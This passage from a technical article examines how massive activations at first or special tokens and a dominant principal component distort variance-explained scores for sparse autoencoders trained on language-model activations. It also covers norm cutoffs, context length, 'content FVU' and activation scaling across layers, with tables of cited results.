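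Massive activations don't require a BOS token either. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B, which doesn't place one before the text, and found massive activations at the first token in layer 7. From that layer on, the token's vector had nearly the same direction for every input, and its length stayed stable through the middle layers.

The size of the largest activations depends heavily on how the model was trained. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and recorded the largest activation in each. It was 3,818 with the standard recipe and 12,275 without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), an increase that would multiply its squared contribution by about ten. Removing weight decay also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, slightly from 10.1 to 10.4. Training on twice as much text lowered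 the largest activation to 1,848 and perplexity to 9.5. A divisor that can change tenfold with a training setting is a poor measure of how much there is to reconstruct.

### When extreme tokens help the score and when they ruin it

Suppose a small share $p$ of tokens is extreme, all at about distance $D$ from the average ordinary token, and that the ordinary tokens have variance $s^2$ around their own mean. Let $r_o$ be the FVU on ordinary tokens alone and $r_x$ the squared error on an extreme token divided by $D^2$. Then

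$$\text{FVU} \approx \frac{r_o + \kappa\, r_x}{1 + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{pD^2}{s^2}.$$

$\kappa$ is the ratio of the variance that the extreme tokens add to the variance among ordinary tokens. When PC1 is essentially the direction of the extreme tokens, $\kappa$ is close to $w_1/(1-w_1)$, which is 29 for the GPT-2 sample. The larger $\kappa$ is, the closer the score is to $r_x$, so extreme tokens improve the score when $r_x$ is below $r_o$ and worsen it when $r_x$ is above $r_o$.

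Delisle and Tan's test of Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, includes examples of both. Qwen Scope's developers excluded activations with extreme norms (lengths) from training but did not specify their cutoff. Delisle and Tan scored the SAEs for Qwen3-8B on 128-token stretches of Wikipedia text, first on all tokens and then without those whose norm exceeded 5, 10 or 20 times the median. The table below gives the results for SAEs with 50 active directions per token, using the cutoff of 10 times the median. The last column gives the value of $r_x$ that the formula implies.

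| Layer | PC1 share, all tokens | FVU, all tokens | Tokens removed | FVU after removal | Implied $r_x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.7% | 1.02 | 0.80% | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| 18 | 99.1% | 0.23 | 0.82% | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 75.0% | 0.07 | 0.82% | 0.28 | below 0.01 |

One token in 128 is 0.78%, so the removed tokens are probably almost all first tokens. They make a reasonable SAE at layer 7 look worse than a constant guess, while an SAE at layer 30 that misses 28% of the variance on ordinary text looks as if it missed 7%. Layer 30 appears to have by far the best dictionary of the three when all tokens are included, but layer 7 has the best score after these tokens are removed.

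At layer 18, the extreme tokens account for almost 99% of the squared error but still improve the score, because they account for an even larger share of the variance. You therefore can't tell from a few tokens' share of the error alone whether they raise or lower the FVU.

A few tokens can also reverse the ranking of two SAEs for the same layer. Qwen Scope has another layer-7 SAE with 100 active directions per token instead of 50. Its FVU is worse on all tokens (1.10 against 1.02) but better after those few tokens are removed (0.21 against 0.24), as one would expect of an SAE that can use twice as many directions.

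At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same tokens. At layer 30, cutoffs of 5 and 10 times the median removed 0.82% of tokens, while a cutoff of 20 times removed none and left the FVU at 0.07. Solving the formula for $D/s$ gives about 200 at layer 7, 115 at layer 18 and 19 at layer 30, which is why the highest cutoff misses the extreme tokens at layer 30. The ratio probably shrinks because ordinary activations grow with depth while the massive ones stay level. The smaller ratio may also explain why the layer-30 SAE reconstructs extreme tokens so well. If the developers used a single cutoff of around 20 times the median, it would have excluded these tokens from training at layers 7 and 18 but not at layer 30.

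### Dropping the BOS token or the first position

The simplest remedy is to leave out the BOS token, or whichever token comes first, but whether this works depends on the model. Delisle and Tan refitted PC1 on different selections of tokens, using sequences of up to 128 tokens. For two models, they also ran the text without adding a BOS token.

| Model | BOS setting | PC1 share, all tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
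|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | default | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | default | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | default | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | default | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | default | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | default | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | none added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

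In GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1-8B with its usual BOS token, dropping one position per sequence removes the whole effect. In the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, it removes very little, because other tokens have massive activations too. An evaluation script that drops the first position can therefore be adequate for one model but almost useless for another.

Running the model without a BOS token is different from excluding that token from the score, and it can make the problem worse. Without a BOS token, Llama-3.1-8B also develops massive activations at later positions, so dropping the first position still leaves PC1 with 91% of the variance. Gemma-2-2B's massive activations, by contrast, depend on the BOS token itself, and without it no direction holds more than 9% of the variance.

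In the default Gemma row, dropping the first position lowered PC1's share only to 66.7%, while dropping special tokens lowered it to 14.9%. With sequences of up to 512 tokens, dropping the first position left the share unchanged at 70.8%. The likely cause is padding, the filler that brings short sequences in a batch up to the same length. If padding is added on the left, it occupies the first position and the BOS token comes later. Selecting which tokens to drop by identity rather than position avoids this mistake.

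Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) left BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens out of training and masked them when computing FVU and the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE. This is a good choice for Gemma-2-2B because it removes most of PC1's dominance. The same mask would have almost no effect on scores for Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 still explains 99.7% of the variance without any special tokens.

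### Shorter texts give higher scores

If the first token of each chunk is extreme, cutting text into shorter chunks creates more extreme tokens. With one per chunk of $T$ tokens, $p$ is $1/T$, and $\kappa$ should fall fourfold when chunks become four times as long. Delisle and Tan scored one released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M on 100,000 tokens at each of three context lengths, without adding a BOS token. The $\kappa$ column below comes from the PC1 shares.

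| Tokens per chunk | PC1 share | $\kappa$ | FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 7.1 | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 2.0 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.49 | 0.119 | 0.178 |

The SAE is the same in every row, but its variance explained falls from 97.6% to 88.1% as chunks lengthen, even though its reconstructions outside PC1 get slightly better. The values of $\kappa$ fall by factors of 3.5 and 4.1, close to the predicted four. Dividing the first row's $\kappa$ of 7.1 by 16 gives a forecast of 0.44 for the last row. If the SAE's error on ordinary tokens stayed at 0.194 and its error on extreme tokens were negligible, the last row's FVU would then be about 0.135. The measured 0.119 is lower mainly because the error outside PC1 also fell.

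Dropping the first position helps only partly. It raises the FVU from 0.024 to 0.040 with 128-token chunks, where PC1 still accounts for 80% of the variance, and from 0.063 to 0.086 with 512-token chunks. Extreme tokens after the first position make up a smaller share of tokens in longer chunks, which suggests that each chunk contains about one or two of them regardless of its length.

The longest contexts consisted of several texts joined by end-of-sequence tokens. Leaving out these 22 separators, from a total of 100,000 tokens, raised the FVU from 0.119 to 0.122. Packing texts this way also changes how often a first token occurs, so two evaluations with the same nominal context length can contain different numbers of extreme tokens.

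Context length varies widely between evaluations. Delisle and Tan cut most of their text at 128 tokens, while Lieberum and colleagues scored Gemma Scope on sequences of 1,024. Without masking, that difference alone would change $\kappa$ by up to a factor of eight. Lieberum and colleagues also tracked SAE performance by token position, because language models tend to predict later tokens better. Short chunks contain only early positions, so their scores can differ from those on long texts even after all extreme tokens are removed.

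### Cutoffs based on norm

A norm cutoff can catch extreme tokens wherever they occur. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how well public SAEs for five models reconstruct activations, using pooled variance explained without centering. At every layer, they first discarded the BOS position for models whose tokenizer adds one, then excluded any token whose squared norm was more than 20 times the layer's median squared norm.

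The rule removed at most 0.4% of tokens for four of the models and at most 0.9% for Pythia-160M. It changed the score by less than 0.03 everywhere except in Qwen3-8B. Without the rule, fewer than one in a thousand of that model's tokens would have dominated the result, and at layers 6 to 15 the excluded tokens held essentially all of the reconstruction error. As expected, this range starts at the layer where Sun, Canziani and colleagues located the jump for Qwen3-8B, in the feed-forward block of layer 6 (counting from zero).

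These SAEs also come from Qwen Scope, so the finding fits Delisle and Tan's result at layer 7. Cagnetta and Acevedo also found that, from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B onward, a text sometimes has a second extreme token in addition to its first token. In their general web and book text, the second was usually a digit. In Wikipedia text, it was the first content token after a short opening one. A list of special tokens would not include either kind, so filtering with one would miss them.

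A cutoff of 20 times the median is much higher when it applies to the norm than when it applies to the squared norm. A squared norm 20 times the median corresponds to a norm about 4.5 times the median, whereas Delisle and Tan's highest cutoff was 20 times the median norm, or 400 times its square. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, the squared-norm cutoff would remove the extreme tokens, while Delisle and Tan's highest cutoff removes none. Cagnetta and Acevedo report that a wide gap separates the two groups of tokens, so the exact threshold doesn't matter for their rule. That holds only while the threshold lies inside the gap, and a histogram of the layer's norms would show whether it does.

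Even a well-placed cutoff only partly fixes the problem if the mean still includes the excluded tokens. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active directions per token and scored them both on all tokens and on only those below ten times the median norm. Variance explained fell from 99.6% to 90.6% for GPT-2 but only from 99.96% to 98.6% for Qwen-2.5-7B, which makes it look as if extreme tokens hardly mattered for Qwen.

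These scores are measured from the mean of all training activations, which the extreme tokens shift as in the hundred-token example. In GPT-2, 1.3% of tokens are about 3,000 away, so they shift the mean by about 39. The square of that shift is roughly 1,500, which adds 38% to the ordinary tokens' variance of about 4,000. Measured from the ordinary tokens' own mean, variance explained would be about 87% instead of 90.6%. The shift matters much more in Qwen-2.5-7B. Outside PC1, the SAE missed 27.8% of the variance on the same tokens, so its score after recentering is probably much closer to 72% than to 98.6%. In the Qwen Scope test, Delisle and Tan filtered both the calibration and test activations, and PC1's share at layers 7 and 18 fell below 3%.

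### Is it fair to leave these tokens out?

One objection is that the model needs these tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues called massive activations indispensable bias terms, and interventions on trained models support this. Shi and colleagues masked coordinates of the first token's vector before it entered attention in Qwen3-4B. Masking all of them, in every layer after the massive activations appear, lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 37.9%. Masking only the 10% of coordinates with the largest normalization weights raised it slightly, to 64.9%. An SAE that completely fails to reconstruct these tokens would substantially harm the model's performance if its output replaced the model's activations at every position.

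But a token can be essential to the model even if it contains little for a dictionary to explain. Delisle and Tan tested this by replacing each token's PC1 coefficient, first with the overall mean and then with the mean for that token's position in the text. The table shows the next-token loss.

| Model | Original | Overall mean | Mean at that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
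| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In the first three models, a fixed number for each position works almost perfectly. The model needs a large value at the start of the text, but that value doesn't depend on the text's content. Reconstructing it accurately shows that the SAE has learned a constant. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, that constant gets over 90% of the weight in the score, which is hard to defend.

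In Qwen-2.5-7B, the position means recover only part of the loss, probably because extreme tokens also occur after the first position, at locations that vary from text to text. To reconstruct these tokens, a dictionary has to recognize where they occur, not just store a constant. But Shi and colleagues' finding for Qwen3-4B suggests that there may be little to represent about an extreme token beyond the fact that it is one.

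Sun, Canziani and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to do without massive activations. With an additional normalization at the output of each block, the largest activation in their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. This doesn't conflict with the damage that Shi and colleagues observed, because a model breaks without massive activations if it learned to rely on them during training. Under different training conditions, it finds another way to absorb excess attention.

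Whether exclusion is fair therefore depends on how people use the SAE. If they study which directions are active on ordinary text, its errors at the first token are irrelevant and a filtered score is the better guide. If they replace activations throughout a text, those errors matter, and a filtered FVU leaves them out. The layer-7 SAE from Qwen Scope explains 76% of the variance on ordinary tokens but does worse than a constant on the tokens that attention heads rely on most. Anyone who splices it into the model should keep the original activations at the excluded positions, including when measuring how much splicing degrades the model.

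## How can one direction hide the error in all the others?

Dropping extreme tokens is one way to stop them from dominating a score. Another is to keep every token but leave out the direction in which the extreme tokens differ from the rest, which is usually PC1. Delisle and Tan call the FVU in the remaining directions content FVU. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss a third of the variance outside PC1.

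### Splitting the score along PC1

Pooled FVU doesn't change when the axes rotate, so rotate them until the first axis points along PC1. Let $E_1$ be the squared error along that axis, summed over tokens, and $V_1$ the squared deviation from the mean along it. Let $E_\perp$ and $V_\perp$ be the same sums for the other $d-1$ axes together. PC1's share of the variance is $w_1 = V_1/(V_1+V_\perp)$, and

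$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{E_1 + E_\perp}{V_1 + V_\perp} = w_1\,\frac{E_1}{V_1} + (1-w_1)\,\frac{E_\perp}{V_\perp}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the FVU along PC1, and the second is content FVU. If PC1 holds 99% of the variance, content FVU has a weight of only 1% in the total. An SAE that reconstructs PC1 perfectly and misses 40% of the variance in the other directions therefore has a total FVU of 0.4%.

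Now let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of the total squared error that lies along PC1. Then $E_\perp$ is $1-\varepsilon$ of the error and $V_\perp$ is $1-w_1$ of the variance, so

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

The approximation holds when $\varepsilon$ is close to zero. The factor $1/(1-w_1)$ depends only on the activations, so a reader who knows $w_1$ for the tokens used to compute a published score can estimate content FVU without running the SAE.

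### Two dictionaries with nearly perfect scores

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text from WikiText-103. Each SAE had four times as many directions as the activations had coordinates, and used up to 64 directions per token. They computed PC1 from 50,000 training activations, then scored the SAEs for nine of the models on 200,000 tokens of test text. The table gives averages over several training runs with different random starting weights. Its last row is for a reconstruction that keeps each token's PC1 component and replaces everything else with the mean.

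| | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1's share of variance ($w_1$) | 99.888% | 96.850% |
| Total FVU | 0.00037 | 0.0044 |
| Content FVU | 0.330 | 0.141 |
| Content FVU divided by total FVU | about 890 | about 32 |
| Variance explained by the SAE | 99.96% | 99.56% |
| Variance explained by PC1 alone | 99.89% | 96.85% |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, one number per token explains 99.89% of the variance. What the SAE learned about the other 3,583 dimensions could add at most 0.11 percentage points to the score, and it added about 0.07. Total scores also rank the two models' reconstructions in the wrong order. Qwen's total FVU is about a twelfth of GPT-2's, even though its content FVU is more than twice as high.

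The approximation fits these SAEs closely, with the measured ratio of content to total FVU within 0.2% of $1/(1-w_1)$ across the nine models. But it requires an extremely accurate reconstruction of PC1, and these SAEs missed roughly a millionth of PC1's variance or less. In Qwen-2.5-7B, error outside PC1 contributes only 0.00037 to total FVU. If the SAE had missed even 0.1% of the variance along PC1, total FVU would have been about 0.0014, and dividing that by $1-w_1$ would give a content FVU of 1.2 instead of the true 0.33.

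Public dictionaries don't always meet this condition. On all tokens, the Qwen Scope SAE for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B had a total FVU of 1.02, with a $w_1$ of 99.71%. The approximation gives a content FVU of about 350, but Delisle and Tan measured 178, because about half of that SAE's error lies along PC1.

As long as PC1 is nearly exact, total and content FVU rank the SAEs for a given layer in the same order, because the factor between them is the same for every SAE. What the total score loses is resolution. Delisle and Tan varied the size of the GPT-2 dictionary and the number of active directions, with ten training runs for each setting. The median results were:

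| Directions in dictionary | Active per token | Variance explained, total | Variance explained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 32 | 99.17% | 81.7% |
| 1,536 | 64 | 99.20% | 82.4% |
| 3,072 | 64 | 99.32% | 85.1% |
| 6,144 | 64 | 99.41% | 86.9% |
| 3,072 | 128 | 99.49% | 88.7% |

All five total scores round to 99%. Outside PC1, the gap between the best and worst settings is 7 percentage points.

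### Did the SAEs learn anything outside PC1?

A content FVU of 0.33 could mean that the SAE has learned little beyond PC1. To find out, Delisle and Tan compared the SAEs with two reconstructions based on principal components. The first uses the 64 components after PC1 for every token. The second uses the 64 components outside PC1 with the largest squared values for each token, which is closer to how a TopK SAE works. The table gives content FVU for four of the models.

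| Model | Next 64 components | Best 64 for each token | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 |

The SAEs had the lowest error in all nine models, so they learn structure outside PC1. They were at a small disadvantage, since both baselines could use all 64 coefficients outside PC1, while the SAE needed some of its 64 to reconstruct PC1. But the SAE selects from four times as many directions as there are components. That probably accounts for only part of its lead, because halving the GPT-2 dictionary in the other experiment raised content FVU only from 0.149 to 0.176. All the methods were evaluated on activations from the training set, but this matters little, because Qwen's SAE scored 0.316 there and 0.330 on test text, both well below 0.472.

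Total FVU would have hidden most of this difference. If the first baseline were also given PC1 exactly, it would explain about 99.93% of Qwen's variance, compared with 99.96% for the SAE.

Qwen-2.5-7B has the narrowest margin of the nine models, and PC1 may be part of the reason. On tokens with very large norms, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active directions are at least slightly aligned with PC1 in both GPT-2 and Qwen. On ordinary tokens, the number falls to about 3 in GPT-2 but only to 27 in Qwen, so Qwen has fewer directions left for everything else. With SAEs that don't have to rebuild PC1 (an approach called PC1 bypass), Qwen's content FVU fell from 0.330 to 0.218.

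The directions that reconstruct PC1 also differ between training runs, because a group of partly aligned directions can reconstruct it as accurately as one fully aligned direction. At most 2.6% of these partly aligned directions had a close match in another run, compared with 47 to 66% of the dictionary as a whole.

### Why massive activations produce one dominant direction

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a single very long vector is enough to make one direction dominate. Take the activations of one text, without subtracting a mean. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. For any direction, add up the squared projections of all the tokens onto it, and call the largest possible sum $\sigma_1^2$. Then

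$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other tokens line up with the first. The proof tries the first token's own direction. The first token contributes its entire squared length $M$ there, and the others contribute $\alpha R$. The best direction can't do worse.

Dividing by the total, $M + R$, gives a lower bound of $(c+\alpha)/(c+1)$ on the top direction's share, where $c = M/R$. Suppose a text has 128 tokens, the first is 100 times as long as each of the others, and $\alpha$ is zero. Then $c$ is $10{,}000/127 \approx 79$, and the top direction accounts for at least 98.7% of the total squared length. If the first token is only ten times as long, the bound drops to 44%. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the bound nearly matched the measured values, and that $\alpha R$ was small next to $M$.

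They also tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing the first layer's feed-forward output from the BOS token. That token's vector normally becomes about a hundred times as long as the others, but with the output removed it stayed within a factor of two. They measured concentration with an entropy that is zero when all the squared length lies in one direction. This entropy normally falls to 0.02 bits, but it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits after the removal.

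The theorem applies to vectors from one text, measured from zero, while PC1 is computed from many pooled texts, measured from the mean. The result carries over only if extreme tokens point in nearly the same direction in every text. Otherwise each text could have its own dominant direction, and none would dominate the pooled data. Findings on massive activations by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, and by Shi and colleagues, suggest that this condition holds. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, a token's PC1 coefficient has a correlation above 0.999 with the length of its vector.

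The earlier formula for extreme tokens used $\kappa$, the variance they add divided by the variance among ordinary tokens. If PC1 is the direction of the extreme tokens, $1/(1-w_1)$ is about $1+\kappa$. If the SAE also reconstructs those tokens almost perfectly, the earlier formula reduces to ordinary-token FVU divided by $1+\kappa$, so content FVU and ordinary-token FVU are roughly equal.

In DINOv2, a vision transformer that processes images in patches, some background patches have extreme activations, and PC1 holds 96.2% of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with an L0 of 32 on DINOv2 before and after redirecting the output of 50 neurons from the patches to an extra token, called a register, which requires no retraining of DINOv2. After the redirection, PC1's share of the variance fell to 4.0%. Total variance explained fell from 98.7% to 58.5%, while variance explained outside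 PC1 fell only from 65.7% to 57.1%. Almost all of the apparent drop in quality came from losing a high-variance direction that was easy to reconstruct.

### Older evidence from cosine similarity and outlier coordinates

Researchers found the same problem in cosine similarity, a common way to compare two activations, before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so large coordinates can dominate it just as they dominate squared error. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured each coordinate's contribution in four models, using random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average similarity. In two layers of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for over 99%.

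These coordinates also determined which pairs looked similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest one from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the old ones. These coordinates, which they called "rogue dimensions", responded most strongly to the first position and to periods, which are also common places for massive activations. Two of the remedies they tested were rescaling every coordinate to unit variance and removing the mean along with the top few principal components. The second is close to what content FVU does. Both generally brought the models' similarity scores closer to human judgments of word similarity, rescaling more consistently.

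One of their results seems to conflict with the later work. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions, whereas removing PC1 from a middle layer seriously damages several models. The choice of layer probably explains the difference, since later attention blocks use the extreme tokens as sinks and no attention block follows the last layer.

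Large values in a few coordinates are surprising because a transformer could in principle use any rotated set of axes for its residual stream. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them out of 1,280. They also measured kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur and should be about 3 if the axes have no special role. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations. They suspected that the main cause was Adam, the training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the existing axes differently from rotated ones.

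FVU depends less on how many outlier coordinates there are than on whether they vary together. Forty coordinates that always vary in the same proportions form a single direction, and PC1 can capture all of them. A rotation would spread their values over all 1,280 coordinates, so a search for large coordinates would find nothing, but $w_1$, total FVU and content FVU would not change.

### Is it right to leave PC1 out?

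The model uses PC1, so leaving it out of the score is a decision about what a dictionary should explain. An SAE that reconstructed everything outside PC1 perfectly but always output the mean along PC1 would have a content FVU of zero. But splicing it into Qwen-2.5-7B would more than triple next-token loss, as the experiment that replaced PC1 coefficients with their mean showed. Its total FVU would be 0.999, which does reflect the failure.

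The argument for leaving out PC1 is that it carries little information about what a text means. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on activations averaged over each text, for four tasks such as identifying a review's sentiment or a news article's topic. With GPT-2's full activations, the average accuracy was 80.02%. Without PC1 it was 80.04%, and with PC1 alone it was 38%, compared with roughly 35% for guessing. The corresponding results for Qwen-2.5-7B were 86.2%, 86.3% and 39%.

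PC1 does carry information, however. In Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted 32% of the variance in how unexpected the next token was, more than the 19% that all the other directions together predicted. This is probably because PC1 marks the BOS token, and the first word of a text is hard to guess. Since this information is only about position, people who use SAEs to find interpretable directions can reasonably set PC1 aside, as long as they check separately that the SAE reconstructs it.

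### Extreme tokens can still affect content FVU

Extreme tokens shift the dataset mean, and dropping tokens does not correct this shift. The shift lies mostly along PC1, so it has little effect on content FVU once PC1 is removed.

But the score still includes tokens with very large norms, and an SAE can make large errors on them in directions other than PC1. This hardly matters in GPT-2, where these tokens account for under 1% of the squared error outside PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they are 1.9% of tokens but account for about a quarter of that error, with an average 18 times that of ordinary tokens. On one sample, leaving them out lowered Qwen's content FVU from 0.323 to 0.278.

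The layer-7 SAE from Qwen Scope is a much more extreme case. Its content FVU is 178, but drops to 0.25 when 0.8% of the tokens are excluded. The SAE's errors on these tokens are enormous compared with the small variance outside PC1. A few tokens can still dominate content FVU after a direction is removed, so 178 is a very misleading measure of how the SAE handles ordinary text.

### One direction may not be enough

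Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved their result for a single massive token. They point out that several such tokens would push the activations into a few directions, not necessarily one. If two kinds of extreme token point in different directions, removing PC1 leaves the second kind in place, and PC2 can then hide errors in the same way.

In the FLUX.1 image model, the first few dozen components hold most of the variance. Suppose 30 components hold 3% each. Removing the first leaves 97% of the variance, and the other 29 hold about nine tenths of that. Content FVU would then be almost the same as total FVU, and both would mainly reflect those components. A ratio close to 1 between the two scores therefore shows only that no single direction is hiding the error.

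In the middle layer of Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 92.4% of the variance and PC2 holds 0.7%. After removing PC1, PC2 accounts for about 9% of what remains, which is large for one direction among 767 but not enough to hide the error in the others. The same derivation works for any number of components. If their combined share of the variance is $W$ and the SAE reconstructs them all almost perfectly, the FVU outside them is about $\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}/(1-W)$. It is hard to decide how many components to remove, because each one takes away more of the ordinary variation that the dictionary is supposed to explain.

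### PC1 depends on the tokens used to find it

A layer's PC1 depends on which tokens are used to fit it. In GPT-2, leaving out the first position gives a different direction. If we removed that direction but scored all tokens, the massive activations would remain in the score, and the resulting "content FVU" would be almost as misleadingly low as total FVU.

The factor $1/(1-w_1)$ is also very sensitive to small changes in $w_1$ when $w_1$ is close to 1. Delisle and Tan measured $w_1$ in Qwen-2.5-7B as 99.87% on sequences of up to 128 tokens and 99.83% on sequences of up to 512. This difference of 0.04 percentage points lowers the factor from about 770 to about 590. The 890-fold gap is therefore specific to that sample of tokens. Content FVU itself can be much more stable, as it was in the test of Pythia-160M at three context lengths.

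Small errors in the fitted direction matter too. If the direction is off by an angle $\delta$, a fraction $\sin^2\delta$ of PC1's variance leaks into the remainder. At one degree, that fraction is 0.03%, but everything outside PC1 in Qwen-2.5-7B is only 0.11% of the total variance. The leak would therefore increase the divisor of content FVU by about 27%. Since the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the leaked variance would add almost no error, and content FVU would fall from 0.33 to about 0.26 without any change in the SAE.

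## Can scores be compared between layers?

Dictionaries for different layers of one model reconstruct vectors whose length and pattern of variation change with depth. The differences in length make raw MSE useless for comparing layers. Dividing by the variance solves that problem, but the share of the variance that is easy to reconstruct also changes from layer to layer.

### Activations grow with depth

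In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the residual-stream vector of an ordinary token gets about 4.5% longer with each layer, at a roughly constant rate from layer 5 to layer 41. The vector at the first position instead grows very quickly in the early layers and shrinks again near the end, as one would expect of a token with massive activations.

Steady growth is a little surprising, because every block works from a normalized copy of the vector. To sustain it, the blocks' outputs must also grow by about 4.5% per layer. The weights seem to be the cause. In the attention blocks, the matrices that determine what each head writes to the stream grow at about the same rate as the outputs. For the feed-forward blocks, researchers tried random input vectors of a standard size, and the outputs still grew with depth, at the expected rate between layers 30 and 43. The feed-forward evidence is weaker, because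 random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real ones and the individual weight matrices did not grow at the expected rate.

The favored explanation for this growth is that a block can more easily overshadow old information, by writing new information slightly larger, than erase it. To erase something from the stream, the block would have to write its exact negative, which is difficult without knowing the vector's true length. Some models do seem able to erase, though, since the vectors get shorter in later layers of some models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia. Vectors still generally grow. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured average lengths over 10 million tokens in six Pythia models and found that they increase across layers.

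Suppose that an SAE misses the same fraction of the squared length at every layer of GPT-2 XL. Its MSE is then proportional to the squared length, and

$$1.045^2 \approx 1.09, \qquad 1.045^{2\times 48} \approx 68 .$$

MSE grows by about 9% per layer, or 68-fold over 48 layers. Between layers 5 and 41, it grows 24-fold. An SAE at layer 41 that misses 5% of the squared length therefore has about six times the MSE of one at layer 5 that misses 20%.

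Newer models show differences at least as large. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, that activation lengths can vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and between locations within a layer. In Delisle and Tan's Qwen Scope test on Qwen3-8B, the distance to the extreme tokens was about 200 times the spread of ordinary tokens at layer 7, but only 19 times at layer 30. If the massive activations stayed the same size between those layers, the ordinary spread grew roughly tenfold, or about 11% per layer. At constant relative error, MSE on ordinary tokens would then increase about 110-fold over those 23 layers.

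### Dividing a layer's activations by one number

The usual remedy is to divide all of a layer's activations by a single number $c$ before training. Lieberum et al. and McDougall et al. choose $c$ so that the average squared length is 1. Researchers at Anthropic have used a similar rule that sets the average length to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For a model with 2,304 coordinates, that length is 48.

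Under the first rule, $c^2$ is the average squared length, so the summed MSE of the scaled activations is the error divided by that average, which is FVU without centering. Under Anthropic's rule, the coordinate-averaged MSE is the error divided by the square of the average length, which is how the 16% for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was calculated.

FVU itself does not change. Let $\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t/c$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}'_t = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t/c$. The dataset mean becomes $\bar{\mathbf{x}}/c$, so

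$$\text{FVU}' = \frac{\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t/c - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t/c\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t/c - \bar{\mathbf{x}}/c\rVert^2} = \frac{c^{-2}\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\rVert^2}{c^{-2}\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2} = \text{FVU}.$$

The same cancellation happens in every ratio used to compute per-token and per-dimension FVU. It requires $c$ to be the same for all tokens. A divisor that varies between tokens changes their relative weights, and therefore the pooled score.

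After training, Lieberum and colleagues rescale the SAE's parameters so that it accepts unscaled activations. For a JumpReLU SAE, one way to do this is to multiply both bias vectors and all the thresholds by $c$ and leave the two matrices unchanged. The thresholds and their inputs are then both $c$ times larger, so the same directions are active. The reconstruction is also $c$ times larger, like the activations, so neither L0 nor FVU changes.

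Scaling does affect training, however. The loss in Gemma Scope is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active directions. Multiplying the loss for scaled activations by $c^2$ doesn't change which SAE is best, and it turns the squared error back into original units:

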